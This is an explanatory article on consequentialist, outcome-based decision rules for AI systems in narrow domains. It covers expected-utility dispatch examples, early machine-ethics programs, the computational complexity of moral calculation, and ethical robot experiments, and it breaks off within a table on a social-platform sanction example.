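# Outcome-Based Decision Rules for AI Systems in Narrow Domains

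## What an outcome-based decision rule is and what makes a domain narrow

An outcome-based decision rule chooses among options solely by the value of their predicted outcomes. A program following such a rule predicts the probable outcome of each option, assigns each outcome a number, and takes the option with the best number. Chess programs choose moves in roughly this way, which is uncontroversial. The method becomes contentious when the outcomes include deaths or injuries, because the software then implements consequentialism, a moral theory that philosophers have debated since the eighteenth century.

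Most of the argument about such programs belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies how machines ought to behave towards people and other machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the field's literature and found 48 systems that had been built or described in enough detail for others to build. Some writers in the field hold that a machine can act rightly by predicting and scoring the outcomes of its options, then taking the best one. Their critics answer that the consequences of an action are too many, too indirect and too distant for anyone to calculate. A more modest claim is that the method works in a narrow domain, a setting whose designers fix in advance the available options, the parties whose outcomes count and the period over which outcomes are counted.

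### The four steps

Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, reduces the problem of programming an ethical robot to a question that people face all day long: given the current situation, what should I do now? An outcome-based rule answers it in four steps. It lists the options. For each option it predicts the outcomes that could follow and how probable each one is. It scores every outcome. Then it chooses, usually by this formula:

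choose the action *a* that maximises Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*

P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the system takes action *a*, and U(*s*) is the value of that outcome. The action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The values come from a utility metric, the number the system uses to score outcomes in its task, such as lives saved or life-years gained.

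In an invented example, a program has one free ambulance and two calls. Sending the ambulance cuts the risk of death from 0.30 to 0.10 at call A, or from 0.20 to 0.05 at call B. The other patient's risk stays the same. Sending it to A saves 0.20 lives in expectation and sending it to B saves 0.15, so the rule picks A.

The subtraction is a shortcut through the full formula. With lives as the metric, and on the assumption that one patient's death has no bearing on the other's, the whole calculation looks like this:

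| Outcome | Value (survivors) | Probability if the ambulance goes to A | Probability if it goes to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both survive | 2 | 0.72 | 0.665 |
| Exactly one survives | 1 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Neither survives | 0 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| Expected survivors | | 1.70 | 1.65 |

Without an ambulance, the expected number of survivors would be 1.50. Subtracting this from the expected number for each choice gives the gains of 0.20 and 0.15. The table also shows something the gains alone don't, which is that sending the ambulance to B leaves the smaller chance that both patients die. A service whose top priority was preventing a double death would send it to B on the same predictions, and its rule would also be outcome-based. Expected utility is the usual way to combine probabilities and values, but the people who build the program have chosen it over other ways.

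Mistakes can enter at every step. The program can't choose an option that is missing from the list. The list should also include doing nothing, since Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a decision not to act has a moral side of its own. In the example, the program can reject holding the ambulance back only because somebody listed that option. The second step depends on the risk figures. The two options differ by 0.05 of a life, so a program that overestimates the benefit at A by more than that will send the ambulance to the wrong patient. The third step includes a value judgement, that one life counts the same as another whatever the patient's age, and only the last step is pure arithmetic.

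### The moral theory behind the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Classic utilitarianism, the best-known version, is more specific. The entry divides it into eleven claims, including that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, that the right act is the one with the best consequences rather than merely satisfactory ones, and that the consequences for all people or sentient beings count. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can accept some and reject others.

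Like classic utilitarianism, a dispatch program adds up outcomes and maximises the total. But it can count lives or life-years instead of pleasure, and it counts only two patients rather than everyone. Objections to classic utilitarianism, and defences of it, may therefore not apply to a narrow outcome-based rule.

Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge an act by its own consequences or by those of a general rule that covers acts of the same kind. The first view is called act consequentialism and the second rule consequentialism. The four-step rule has the act form, since it scores each dispatch separately. But the manager who installs the program is choosing a policy, the fixed mapping from situations to actions that a deployed system applies in every case, and a policy can have consequences that do not appear in any single dispatch. The manager's decision therefore calls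 for something closer to rule consequentialism, even if the software uses the act form.

Consequentialists also disagree about whether to judge an act by its actual or its expected consequences. In the encyclopedia's example, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. Judged by actual consequences, Alice acted wrongly, and some utilitarians accept this and call it blameless wrongdoing. Others judge her by the consequences she could have expected and conclude that she did nothing wrong. A program cannot know the actual consequences when it chooses, so an outcome-based rule always uses expected ones. If the patient at A dies despite the ambulance and the patient at B dies because it did not come, choosing A was still the correct output of the rule.

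This does not excuse every bad result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes foreseen from foreseeable consequences with the case of Bob, who feeds his children a rotten hamburger because he has not looked at it. He did not foresee their illness, though he easily could have. The designers of a dispatch program are in Bob's position if its risk model leaves out information that the service had on file. The program chose the option with the best predicted outcome, but the designers could easily have improved the prediction.

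The most relevant distinction for machines is between a standard of rightness, which states what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for working out what to do before acting. Critics have long objected that utilitarianism requires agents to calculate all the consequences of each act for every person for all time, which is impossible. Most consequentialists reply that they never proposed it as a decision procedure. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick each wrote that people need not do the calculation before acting. The encyclopedia compares this to golf, where physical laws govern the ball's flight but the player doesn't calculate forces. It also gives the example of investing, where total return is the standard for a good stock but buying an index fund may be the better method.

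This reply is a good defence of the theory, but it doesn't defend an outcome-based decision rule, which is a procedure by definition. A program that scores its options and takes the best is doing the calculation that Bentham excused people from. The critics' complaint therefore applies fully to the program unless its designers reduce the amount of calculation.

The standard still has one use, which is choosing among procedures. A health service can compare results to see whether patients do better under a program that calculates expected lives saved or under a plain rule that the first caller gets the ambulance. Utilitarians usually advise people against calculating because people miscalculate too often. Whether a given program miscalculates less in a given domain has to be measured, and the answer may well differ between ambulances and, say, prison sentences.

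### Jeremy

Jeremy, an early program named after Jeremy Bentham, implements hedonistic act utilitarianism almost literally. That theory holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure when everyone it affects counts equally. Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described the program in *Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories*, a 2005 paper from AAAI's autumn symposium.

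*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how Jeremy works. The user enters a description of an action and the name of a person it affects, then picks one of five amounts of pleasure for that person, from "very pleasurable" through neutral to "very displeasurable", and rates that outcome as very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely. The user repeats this for each person and each action under consideration. Jeremy converts the amounts to 2, 1, 0, –1 and –2, and the likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies amount by likelihood for each person, adds up the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If two actions tie for the highest total, it displays both, since the theory counts them as equally right.

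This is a simplified form of the expected-utility formula. It sums over people and uses one estimated effect per person for each action, whereas the general formula allows for a range of possible effects. A single amount and likelihood cannot represent a drug that would probably help a patient a great deal but could also harm her badly.

The coarse scale can hide differences between options, as the ambulance example shows. Suppose a dispatcher entered the two calls into Jeremy. Survival would be "very pleasurable" for either patient. The chance that the ambulance makes the difference is 0.20 at A and 0.15 at B, and the closest label for both is "not very likely". Each option would then score 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so Jeremy would report a tie, while the full calculation ranks A higher. This may not matter much for a program that gives rough advice on everyday dilemmas, but a dispatcher would lose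 the difference needed to choose between the calls.

Jeremy leaves most of the work to the user, who chooses which actions to compare, identifies the people affected, and estimates how much each person would gain or lose and how likely that is. The user also decides how far ahead to look, because the input screen has no field for time. Of the four steps, the user does the listing, the predicting and much of the scoring, while the program supplies a fixed scale and does the arithmetic.

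Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people, and perhaps better, given the same data that people would need. They acknowledge that getting this data is a problem for artificial intelligence in general, and give it as one reason to begin with programs that advise, since these can ask a person for the data. Jeremy is therefore good evidence that the last step is easy to automate, but almost no evidence about the second. The division of labour between people and programs has shifted since 2005. A dispatch program built today could take its risk figures from a statistical model of past calls instead of having someone type in "somewhat likely", but a person would still have to decide what the model should predict, for whom, and up to what date.

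### The three limits of a narrow domain

A domain is narrow when its designers have fixed three limits before the program handles its first case. The first limit is on the options. In the ambulance example, the program can send the vehicle to A, send it to B or hold it back, but it cannot telephone a neighbour who is a nurse. The second limit is on the parties, and here the calculation counts only the two patients. The third is on the period. A risk of death always means a risk of death by some date, and that date is the program's horizon, after which the rule stops counting consequences.

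It is easy to fix the options and the people considered but forget to fix the time period. After building Jeremy, Anderson and colleagues built MedEthEx, an adviser for a single type of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The options are therefore fixed at two, and the decision centres on one patient. MedEthEx weighs three duties, each on a short scale, so only 18 different cases can arise. It is not an outcome-based rule in the strict sense, because it gives weight to respecting the patient's autonomy regardless of the consequences. Still, its users must estimate how much harm an action will probably cause or prevent, and the scale doesn't specify by when the harm has to occur. Two users could therefore enter different numbers for the same patient if one considers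 the next week and the other the next ten years.

A domain is narrow in this sense when its specification has fixed limits, but decisions made within those limits can still affect the world outside them. In chess, they have little effect outside the game. The rules fix the moves and the players, the game ends, and the choice between a bishop and a knight changes very little for anyone else. Ambulance dispatch can have equally sharp limits on paper, but every dispatch has effects on people and at times that the program does not count. The modest claim for outcome-based rules therefore depends on two separate conditions, that the domain has fixed limits and that little of importance happens outside the calculation. Designers can meet the first condition by writing the limits into the specification, but they have to investigate whether the second holds.

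### Effects outside the calculation

Three kinds of effect can spoil a calculation that is correct on its own terms.

A side effect is a change that the system causes but its utility metric does not score. For example, sending the ambulance to A leaves the patient at B in severe pain for longer. He is one of the parties and the pain falls within the period, but the metric counts only deaths, so his pain does not affect the choice.

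A higher-order effect arises because people or systems respond to the first effect or to the rule itself. For example, callers may learn that the program prioritises those who would benefit most from an ambulance, and begin to describe their symptoms in terms that score highly. No single dispatch causes this, and a program that scores dispatches one at a time cannot detect it.

A distant effect falls beyond the horizon or affects parties who aren't counted. The patient saved at A may have a child years later who would otherwise never have lived, and that child will affect other people. Some philosophers think such effects leave us clueless, meaning we have no adequate basis for judging which option has the better total consequences.

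These kinds of effect can overlap. If callers take years to change how they describe their symptoms, the effect is both higher-order and distant. The distinction is still useful because each kind needs a different fix. A designer can account for the pain at B by adding a term for pain to the metric. To account for callers who exaggerate, the designer needs a model of how people react, which extra terms for individual patients can't provide. To account for the unborn child, the designer would have to extend the time horizon, which would bring in many other effects as well.

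One proposal in philosophy would remove many of these effects by counting only an act's proximate consequences. The law often holds that people have caused only the harms their acts proximately caused, so a later voluntary act by someone else, or a coincidence, breaks the chain of causation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman is given steak knives whose pattern reminds her of something her husband did, and she stabs him to death. Most people would say that she caused the death and the giver did not. A consequentialist could adopt this notion of cause, and agents would then not need to predict remote consequences. According to the entry, no one seems to have developed the idea, and it departs a long way from the consequentialist tradition.

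For a dispatch program, the proposal would leave out an effect that matters. Callers who exaggerate act voluntarily, so their exaggeration would break the causal chain and not be counted, even though the operator could foresee it and it would make the program work worse. A horizon set by date at least includes whatever happens before that date, provided someone has thought to model it.

### The dispute over computing consequences

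Defenders think the method suits machines because its central operation is a calculation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute has published a strong form of this argument, which holds that consequentialism is inherently algorithmic and that a machine would compute utility more reliably and impartially than humans ever could. Anderson and colleagues more cautiously suggest that an ideal version of Jeremy might calculate strictly where people estimate, favour nobody, and consider all possible actions. Critics argue that the calculation cannot even begin. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, write that key ethical principles appear to be computationally intractable because any action has "essentially limitless" consequences. They add that engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but that moral behaviour has no clear specification.

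The two sides are largely talking about different steps. Strict sums and impartiality help with scoring and choosing. Limitless consequences make predicting difficult, and a machine's perfect addition doesn't help there if nobody can tell it what to add. Anderson and colleagues in effect concede this when they make their conclusion depend on the data. They gave up hedonistic act utilitarianism for a different reason. They report that most ethicists think it can permit violating a person's rights for the sake of a greater total, as when killing one person would save five, and better prediction would not solve that problem.

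Allen and colleagues ask how an ethical theory can give people sufficient guidance if nobody can implement it as a computer program. The usual answer is that the theory is a standard and people may decide by other means, but the builder of a machine still needs a procedure. A narrow domain makes one possible because its designers fix the options, parties and period, so the outcomes are no longer "limitless". Allen and colleagues describe a similar idea, "bounded morality", for systems that engineers build out of constraints. They expect such a system to behave inoffensively so long as every situation it meets fits what its designers predicted. The same condition applies to a bounded outcome-based rule. Even when that condition holds, a finite list of outcomes may be far too long for a computer to work through in the time that a dispatcher has.

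## How much calculation a bounded problem needs

A finite list of outcomes can grow slowly or very quickly as a domain gets bigger. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) works out how fast the list grows for several kinds of consequentialist problem, starting with the easiest and removing its simplifications one at a time.

He uses computational complexity theory, which measures the difficulty of a problem by the resources a computer needs to solve it, mainly time and memory. The theory counts time in machine operations because a faster computer finishes sooner but still performs the same number of them. A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of operations that stays below a fixed power of the problem's size, *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It is intractable if every method needs a number that grows faster than any such power, as 2ⁿ does. These labels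 describe growth, so they can mislead about particular cases. An intractable problem may be trivial when *n* is 5, and a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ operations is impractical even though it counts as tractable.

### Choosing when the outcomes are known

Stenseke first sets prediction aside by assuming that the program has an oracle, an imaginary device that gives the value of any action's outcome in a single operation. With *n* actions, the program queries the oracle *n* times and stores the best result so far. His version of this search takes at most 3 + 5*n* operations, or 18 for the three options of the invented ambulance program. Scoring each outcome on several values and adding up the scores multiplies the work by the number of values, but the program still needs little computation.

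The program needs more calculation once it can combine actions into plans. If a plan can be any non-empty set of actions, *n* actions give 2ⁿ – 1 plans. If order also matters, the number grows roughly as *n*! (*n* factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*).

| Available actions | Plans of one action | Plans of up to two, order ignored | Plans of any length, order ignored | Plans of any length, order counted |
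|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to check all the plans counted in the last entry of the bottom row. If plans are limited to two actions, their number grows only with the square of *n*, whether or not order counts.

The program has to check every plan because the value of a combination may be unrelated to the values of its parts. Stenseke illustrates this with a salad bar, where someone who likes pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately may find them disgusting together. If the values added up, the program could check each action once and include those with a positive value, so twenty actions would take twenty checks. The program can therefore handle a long list of options as long as the options do not interact.

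Dispatch decisions do interact. Suppose the ambulance could take the second call after finishing the first. Besides holding back, the service would have four plans: A only, B only, A then B, and B then A. The last two include the same visits but have different outcomes, because a different patient waits in each. With two calls, the plans are easy to compare, but a service that planned long sequences of visits would soon be in the right-hand column of the table. Stenseke adds that many general planning tasks are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a power of the problem's size.

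### Predicting outcomes from causes

A real program has no oracle, so it has to work out how probable each outcome is from what it knows about causes. A common tool for this is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point stands for a variable, such as whether it is raining, and arrows run from each variable to the ones it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. A complete state assigns a value to every variable, and multiplying the matching entries from each table gives its probability. Adding the probabilities of all the states in which an event occurs gives the probability of that event.

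Stenseke's example models a runaway trolley as a network of eight yes-or-no variables, including rain, the number of operators at work, whether they are stressed and whether somebody pulls the lever. These variables have 256 combinations, so a computer can list them all. Thirty variables would have more than a billion, and there is almost certainly no method that always avoids listing them.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in tractable time, even if finding one is hard. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no tractable method, although nobody has proved it.

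Inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard because a network can encode satisfiability, another NP-hard problem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. In the network, each statement has its own variable with a 50 per cent chance of being true. Other variables compute the parts of the formula, and a final variable is true exactly when the whole formula is. The final variable has a probability above zero of being true only if some assignment works. A program that could quickly compute this probability in any network could therefore quickly solve satisfiability.

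Estimating the probability instead of calculating it exactly doesn't help in general. If a method guaranteed an estimate within 10 per cent of the true probability, the estimate would be zero exactly when the true probability was zero, so we could use it to answer the same question. Stenseke reports that approximation becomes tractable when the network contains no conditional probabilities close to zero, but the encoding just described contains many.

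Some networks are easy to compute, however. In a chain, each variable influences only the next. Traffic might affect when an ambulance arrives, which affects the patient's condition on arrival, which affects survival. The program computes the probabilities for the second variable from those for the first, then discards the first and moves on. If each variable has *v* possible values, each step takes about *v*² multiplications, so a chain of *n* variables takes about *n* × *v*². Thirty yes-or-no variables in a chain need about 120 multiplications, while the full list has about a billion combinations. Networks that are close to a simple branching tree can also be manageable.

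But a chain diagram may leave out causal links that exist in the world. If heavy rain both slows the ambulance and makes the crash at A more serious, the diagram needs a second route from rain to survival. Leaving it out keeps the arithmetic simple but makes the prediction wrong. Stenseke calls this an uncomfortable trade-off, because the constraints that make inference tractable may not hold in reality.

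### Looking further ahead with partial information

Many decisions come in sequence, and each one changes the situation in which the next arises. The standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the earlier history makes no difference. The program looks for a policy that maximises

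E[Σ γᵗ × R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)], summed over the time steps *t* up to the horizon

Here R(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, and E is the expected value. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts. If γ is 1, a reward ten steps away counts as much as one now.

When the states are few enough to list and the program can tell which one it is in, the computation grows only in proportion to the horizon. The program can start at the horizon, find the best last action for each state, use those values to find the best action one step earlier, and so on back to the present. The number of states is the main difficulty, since twenty yes-or-no facts already define more than a million states.

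Planning further ahead requires much more calculation when a program can't observe the state directly. A partially observable Markov decision process represents this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one given the hidden state. The ambulance program faces this problem because it receives only the caller's description, not the patient's actual condition. The best action can depend on everything observed so far. If each step can bring either of two observations, there are 1,024 possible histories after ten steps and more than a million after twenty. The model can also be used to calculate the value of information, so a program that used it could work out whether asking the caller another question justifies the delay.

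Finding the best policy under partial observation is undecidable when the horizon is infinite, which means that no algorithm can solve every instance. When the horizon is finite, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it is solvable but very hard in general, though it can be easy if the horizon is short and there are few observations.

Programs often learn a policy by trial and error instead of solving these models exactly. This method, called reinforcement learning, has produced superhuman players of Go and other games. Stenseke points out that games suit it because their states are simple, their rewards are clear, and a bad move in a simulated game harms nobody. A dispatch program could practise on simulated calls, but a health service could not let it learn by sending real ambulances to the wrong patients.

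### Storing the answer as a rule

If the same situation keeps coming up, the program can do the calculation once and store the result. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius measured how much computation this saves. They built simulated environments of ten situations, each with several possible actions, and gave every action a random value between –40 and +40. The programs started without these values and obtained each one by performing the action. Each program made 300 decisions, and Stenseke and Balkenius counted the steps each decision took.

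The first of the three algorithms tries every action in a situation. After that, each time the situation recurs, it compares all the stored values and takes the action with the highest. The second takes the first action it finds with a positive stored value, and tries something new only if there is none. The third explores like the first, but once it has found the best action, it stores a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" and looks the rule up from then on.

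All three algorithms began to stabilize after about 100 decisions. The one that accepted any positive value needed much less calculation than the exhaustive one, but its results were satisfactory rather than optimal. The one that stored rules reached the same optimal values as the exhaustive one with a twentieth of the calculation.

Stenseke and Balkenius describe the winner as a hybrid of consequentialism and deontology, the family of theories that judge acts by duties and rules. In their setting, though, the rule is a stored answer to an outcome calculation and has no independent moral authority. How much calculation it saves also depends on the simulation. The same ten situations kept returning, and their values never changed and involved no chance, so a stored rule could not go out of date. Emergency calls rarely repeat exactly, so a service would have to sort them into categories before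 it could store rules for them, and each category would hide differences between patients.

The study is useful mainly as a warning against general statements about which moral theory requires less computation. Stenseke and Balkenius cite two earlier analyses that disagree. One found that consequentialist and deontological evaluation both take exponential time in the worst case. The other found that some deontological checks on a plan take time proportional to the plan's size, while utilitarian evaluation is PSPACE-complete. The results evidently depend largely on how the analyst formulates the problem.

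### A robot with a half-second deadline

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested an outcome-based rule on physical robots, where the calculation had to run in real time. A small wheeled robot, A, had to reach a goal without entering a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but it turned aside to avoid collisions, so A could rescue it by moving into its path.

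A "consequence engine" predicted what would happen to both robots under each of A's possible next actions. Its simulator ran on a nearby laptop at about 600 times real speed, so it could simulate about 300 seconds of events in half a second. Winfield and colleagues used this capacity to simulate about 30 actions for 10 seconds each, though they could have simulated 10 actions for 30 seconds each instead. The engine repeated the simulations every half second, starting from the robots' latest positions.

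The paper explains the rule with four actions and a danger score for each robot or person: 0 for safe, 4 for a slow collision and 10 for falling into the hole. If the robot turns left, goes straight or stands still, the human scores 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the human and both score 4. The rule compares the human's scores first. If they are all equal, it considers only the robot's safety. Here, turning right gives the human the lowest score, so the rule selects the collision. The working robots chose from a larger set of actions, using weighted sums that gave similar preferences.

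A avoided the hole in every run when it was alone in the arena, and rescued H in every run when H was in danger. Winfield and colleagues then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58 per cent and both in 9 per cent. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) reports that A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

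Those 14 failures were avoidable because, as Winfield notes, there was clearly time to rescue one robot. Videos of the runs showed A starting towards one, turning towards the other almost at once, and reaching neither. The engine kept no memory of its previous choice and rescored every action twice a second. When two rescues scored almost the same, a small change in position could reverse their order. Each choice was defensible on its own, but switching between rescues was worse than completing either one. The engine scored only single actions, so it never compared those sequences. The successes in this trial came partly from luck, when slight differences in starting time or position led the engine to detect one robot's danger first.

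An ambulance program that recalculated during the journey could fail in the same way. Its two options differ by only 0.05 of a life, so small revisions to the risk figures could turn the vehicle round more than once. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for picking one robot, but they deliberately left it out because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. That is a fair point about which robot to save, but a rule to finish a rescue once it has begun needs much less moral theory, because it saves more robots whichever one comes first.

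### What later versions changed

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the engine as a separate component with explicit priorities. It first keeps the actions best for humans, then chooses from these the ones best for the robot. They checked the program with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a system instead of a sample. This requires a finite number of states, so they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid that had a hole in the middle and two humans, each with a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step.

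They proved that the robot saved a human whenever it registered the danger and had a safe path to that human. They also tested the engine separately from the grid, on four abstract actions with every possible combination of predicted outcomes. The engine selected an action that it predicted would put a human in the hole only if it predicted the same result for every other action.

Yet in the grid, the second human had a 71.8 per cent probability of falling into the hole. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, which left the hole between it and that human. Nobody was in detectable danger at that point, so the engine allowed the move. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the engine simulates one action at a time and cannot detect when an action leads to a position where only bad options remain. They had proved that the program chose correctly from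 its predictions, but those predictions didn't extend far enough ahead. The 71.8 per cent applies only to this crude grid and doesn't estimate how the physical robots would perform.

*An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) applied the idea to humanoid robots and cut the number of options from about 30 to at most five. These were the two places where a robot might be heading and three points along the endangered robot's predicted path. The program dropped any point its own robot could not reach in time. It also imposed an action only if its score was at least 0.2 higher than the next best, which stopped small fluctuations from causing needless switches between actions.

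This margin looks like a fix for the dithering seen in 2014, but all four experiments had only one robot in danger, so they did not test it on the case that had failed. It might also create a new failure. If two rescues scored about the same from the start, neither would lead by 0.2, and a robot following the rule literally would continue towards its original goal. For the margin to work, the program also needs a way to choose its initial course.

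### The halting problem

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, makes the more radical argument that some machines cannot be moral because nobody can guarantee that their calculations will end. The argument is based on the halting problem. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s established that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

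Passamonti applies this to machines that infer their moral principles from data. Such a machine has to judge whether a proposed action has some moral property and is consistent with all its earlier commitments. A "Moral Checking Machine" that could determine in advance whether the machine will ever reach a judgement would have to solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. He gives the example of a military drone that has locked on to an air base when civilians gather beside the target. If the drone's new calculation never finishes, the drone carries out the strike by default. He concludes that these machines are not moral agents, because a moral agent must be able to reach a decision in all circumstances.

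The theorem is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Turing proved that no single checker can determine, for every program, whether it stops. Engineers can still prove that a particular program stops, and this is often easy. Stenseke's search through *n* actions ends after at most 3 + 5*n* operations because it passes through a fixed list once. Working back from a finite horizon through a finite set of states also ends. Passamonti treats the obscurity of learned principles as a reason to doubt that the calculation will finish, but a neural network of fixed size performs a fixed number of operations on each input, so its running time can be known even if nobody understands what it has learned.

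Designers can also add a timer. If the calculation has not produced an answer after a set time, the system stops it and takes a fixed fallback action, so the system always acts. The drone is dangerous because its fallback is to strike, and its designers could have chosen to make it abort instead. People also freeze or run out of time, which is why organisations give them standing orders. This counts against Passamonti's claim that a human operator, unlike the drone, would always reach a decision.

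Passamonti's argument is mostly not aimed at narrow outcome-based rules, and he leaves open how far it applies to machines with a limited range of action or with principles that programmers wrote in explicitly. Deadlines are still a practical problem for such rules, because a calculation that is certain to end may take two hundred years, and a timer guarantees an action but not a good one. Passamonti says that he reaches the same conclusion as Stenseke without the complex mathematics, but Stenseke's results on combined actions concern problems that a computer can always solve given enough time. For an ambulance service, keeping the amount of calculation from growing quickly with the size of the problem matters much more than undecidability.

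### Feasible calculations and true models

Miles Brundage stated the limits more broadly in *Limitations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2014), which Stenseke lists among the informal forerunners of his own analysis. Brundage argued that building ethics into machines may make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limited computing power of any agent, and the complexity of the world. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but he mostly means machines that find the exact best answer to problems of any size. In a narrow domain, designers can keep the problem small enough that limited computing power is not an obstacle.

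The three limits that define a narrow domain help keep the calculation small. A fixed list of options caps the number of actions, a fixed set of parties limits the number of variables, and a near horizon limits the number of histories. But a problem with twenty actions that interact and whose order matters would satisfy all three limits and still overwhelm a computer. The options also have to be few or largely independent, the causes have to form a chain or something close to one, and the program has to be able to observe most of what matters. Hard constraints can shorten the search further by removing options before the program scores them. The two-call ambulance problem easily meets these conditions, and a computer would do its arithmetic in far less than a second.

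That speed doesn't show that the figures in the arithmetic are right, since the program would run just as fast with wrong ones. Designers often reduce the computation needed by leaving things out of the model, which can make it less accurate. Winfield and colleagues had their engine assume that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed. This was slightly wrong but did little harm, because the engine corrected the robots' positions every half second. A dispatch program gets no such correction, since a patient's survival may not be known until long after the ambulance has left.

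A health service can still check part of the model against its records. If the model is accurate, about one in ten patients who received an ambulance and had a predicted risk of death of 0.10 will have died. The predicted risk of 0.30 without an ambulance is harder to check, because the records don't show what would have happened to the same patients without one. The service could look at similar patients who had to wait, but they may have waited because their calls sounded less urgent, in which case the comparison would understate the ambulance's benefit. The program ranks its options by the difference between the two risks, which no single patient's record can confirm.

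## Higher-order effects: how responses change the ranking of options

Suppose the health service has confirmed that its risk figures are correct. The hypothetical ambulance program still picks A, because the ambulance would save an expected 0.20 lives there and 0.15 at B. But serving A keeps the ambulance away longer than serving B would, and other people will call while it is gone. If the longer absence results in an expected 0.06 additional deaths among those later callers, A's figure falls to 0.14, which is 0.01 below B's.

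The only change is that the program now counts what happens when the rest of the dispatch system has to manage without the vehicle, which is a higher-order effect. Each patient's risk is the same as before. To count this effect, the designers had to add later callers, who were outside the original calculation. The choice also depends on a new estimate, because A would still be ahead if the harm from reduced coverage were below 0.05. This harm is fairly easy to estimate because the service records how many calls arrive at each hour and how long they wait, and the ambulance's absence does not affect how many people fall ill.

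Callers who learn which words raise their priority are harder to allow for. The risk model was fitted to past calls, in which those words tended to come from patients who gained a great deal from an ambulance. Once people with minor complaints use them too, the program may estimate a gain of 0.20 for a sprained ankle. The service will also fit its next model to records that include these exaggerated calls, so the rule gradually makes its own data less reliable.

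### Breadth, depth and regret

The first version of the program missed the coverage cost because it counted too few people. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a way to measure the loss from such omissions. It represents the world as a network of the people or groups that matter morally, with links between those who directly influence each other and the direction of influence marked. At every step, the state of each person or group changes according to its own current state, its neighbours' states and the agent's action. A welfare function scores the whole network at each step, and the true value of an action is the discounted sum of these scores over an infinite future.

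No real agent can compute that sum for a whole society, so agents have to simplify. Breadth is the number of points plus the number of links in the agent's picture of the network. An agent can reduce breadth by merging several people into one point, but then it has to treat them all alike. Depth, or the agent's horizon, is the number of steps it follows. Regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action the agent takes. If the ambulance program leaves out only the coverage cost, choosing A has a regret of 0.01 lives.

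Breadth and depth compete for the same computing budget. For breadth *b* and horizon *H*, the framework's cost model is

cost = *c*₁ × *b* + *c*₂ × *b* × *H*ᵖ, where *p* is at least 1

The first term is the part of the budget used to store the picture, and the second is the part used to simulate it. If *p* is 1 and the budget is large, an agent that doubles its breadth must roughly halve its horizon. Kanwal and colleagues chose this formula for its simplicity, and it leaves out the search through combinations of actions, which can make planning intractable.

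The worked example is a platform with five accounts. Two belong to extremists and two to moderates, and a fifth, the connector, links the two pairs. The platform can sanction accounts once, at the start. A sanction immediately lowers an account's polarisation and cuts its influence on its neighbours to a tenth. It also creates resentment, which raises polarisation and fades by 5 per cent each step. The welfare function penalises polarisation and disagreement, so every score is negative and the one nearest zero is best. The discount factor is 0.9.

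| Horizon | No sanction | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | –0.765 | –0.297 | –0.088 |
| 10 steps | –1.304 | –0.581 | –0.715 |
| Infinite | –1.348 | –0.634 | –0.955 |

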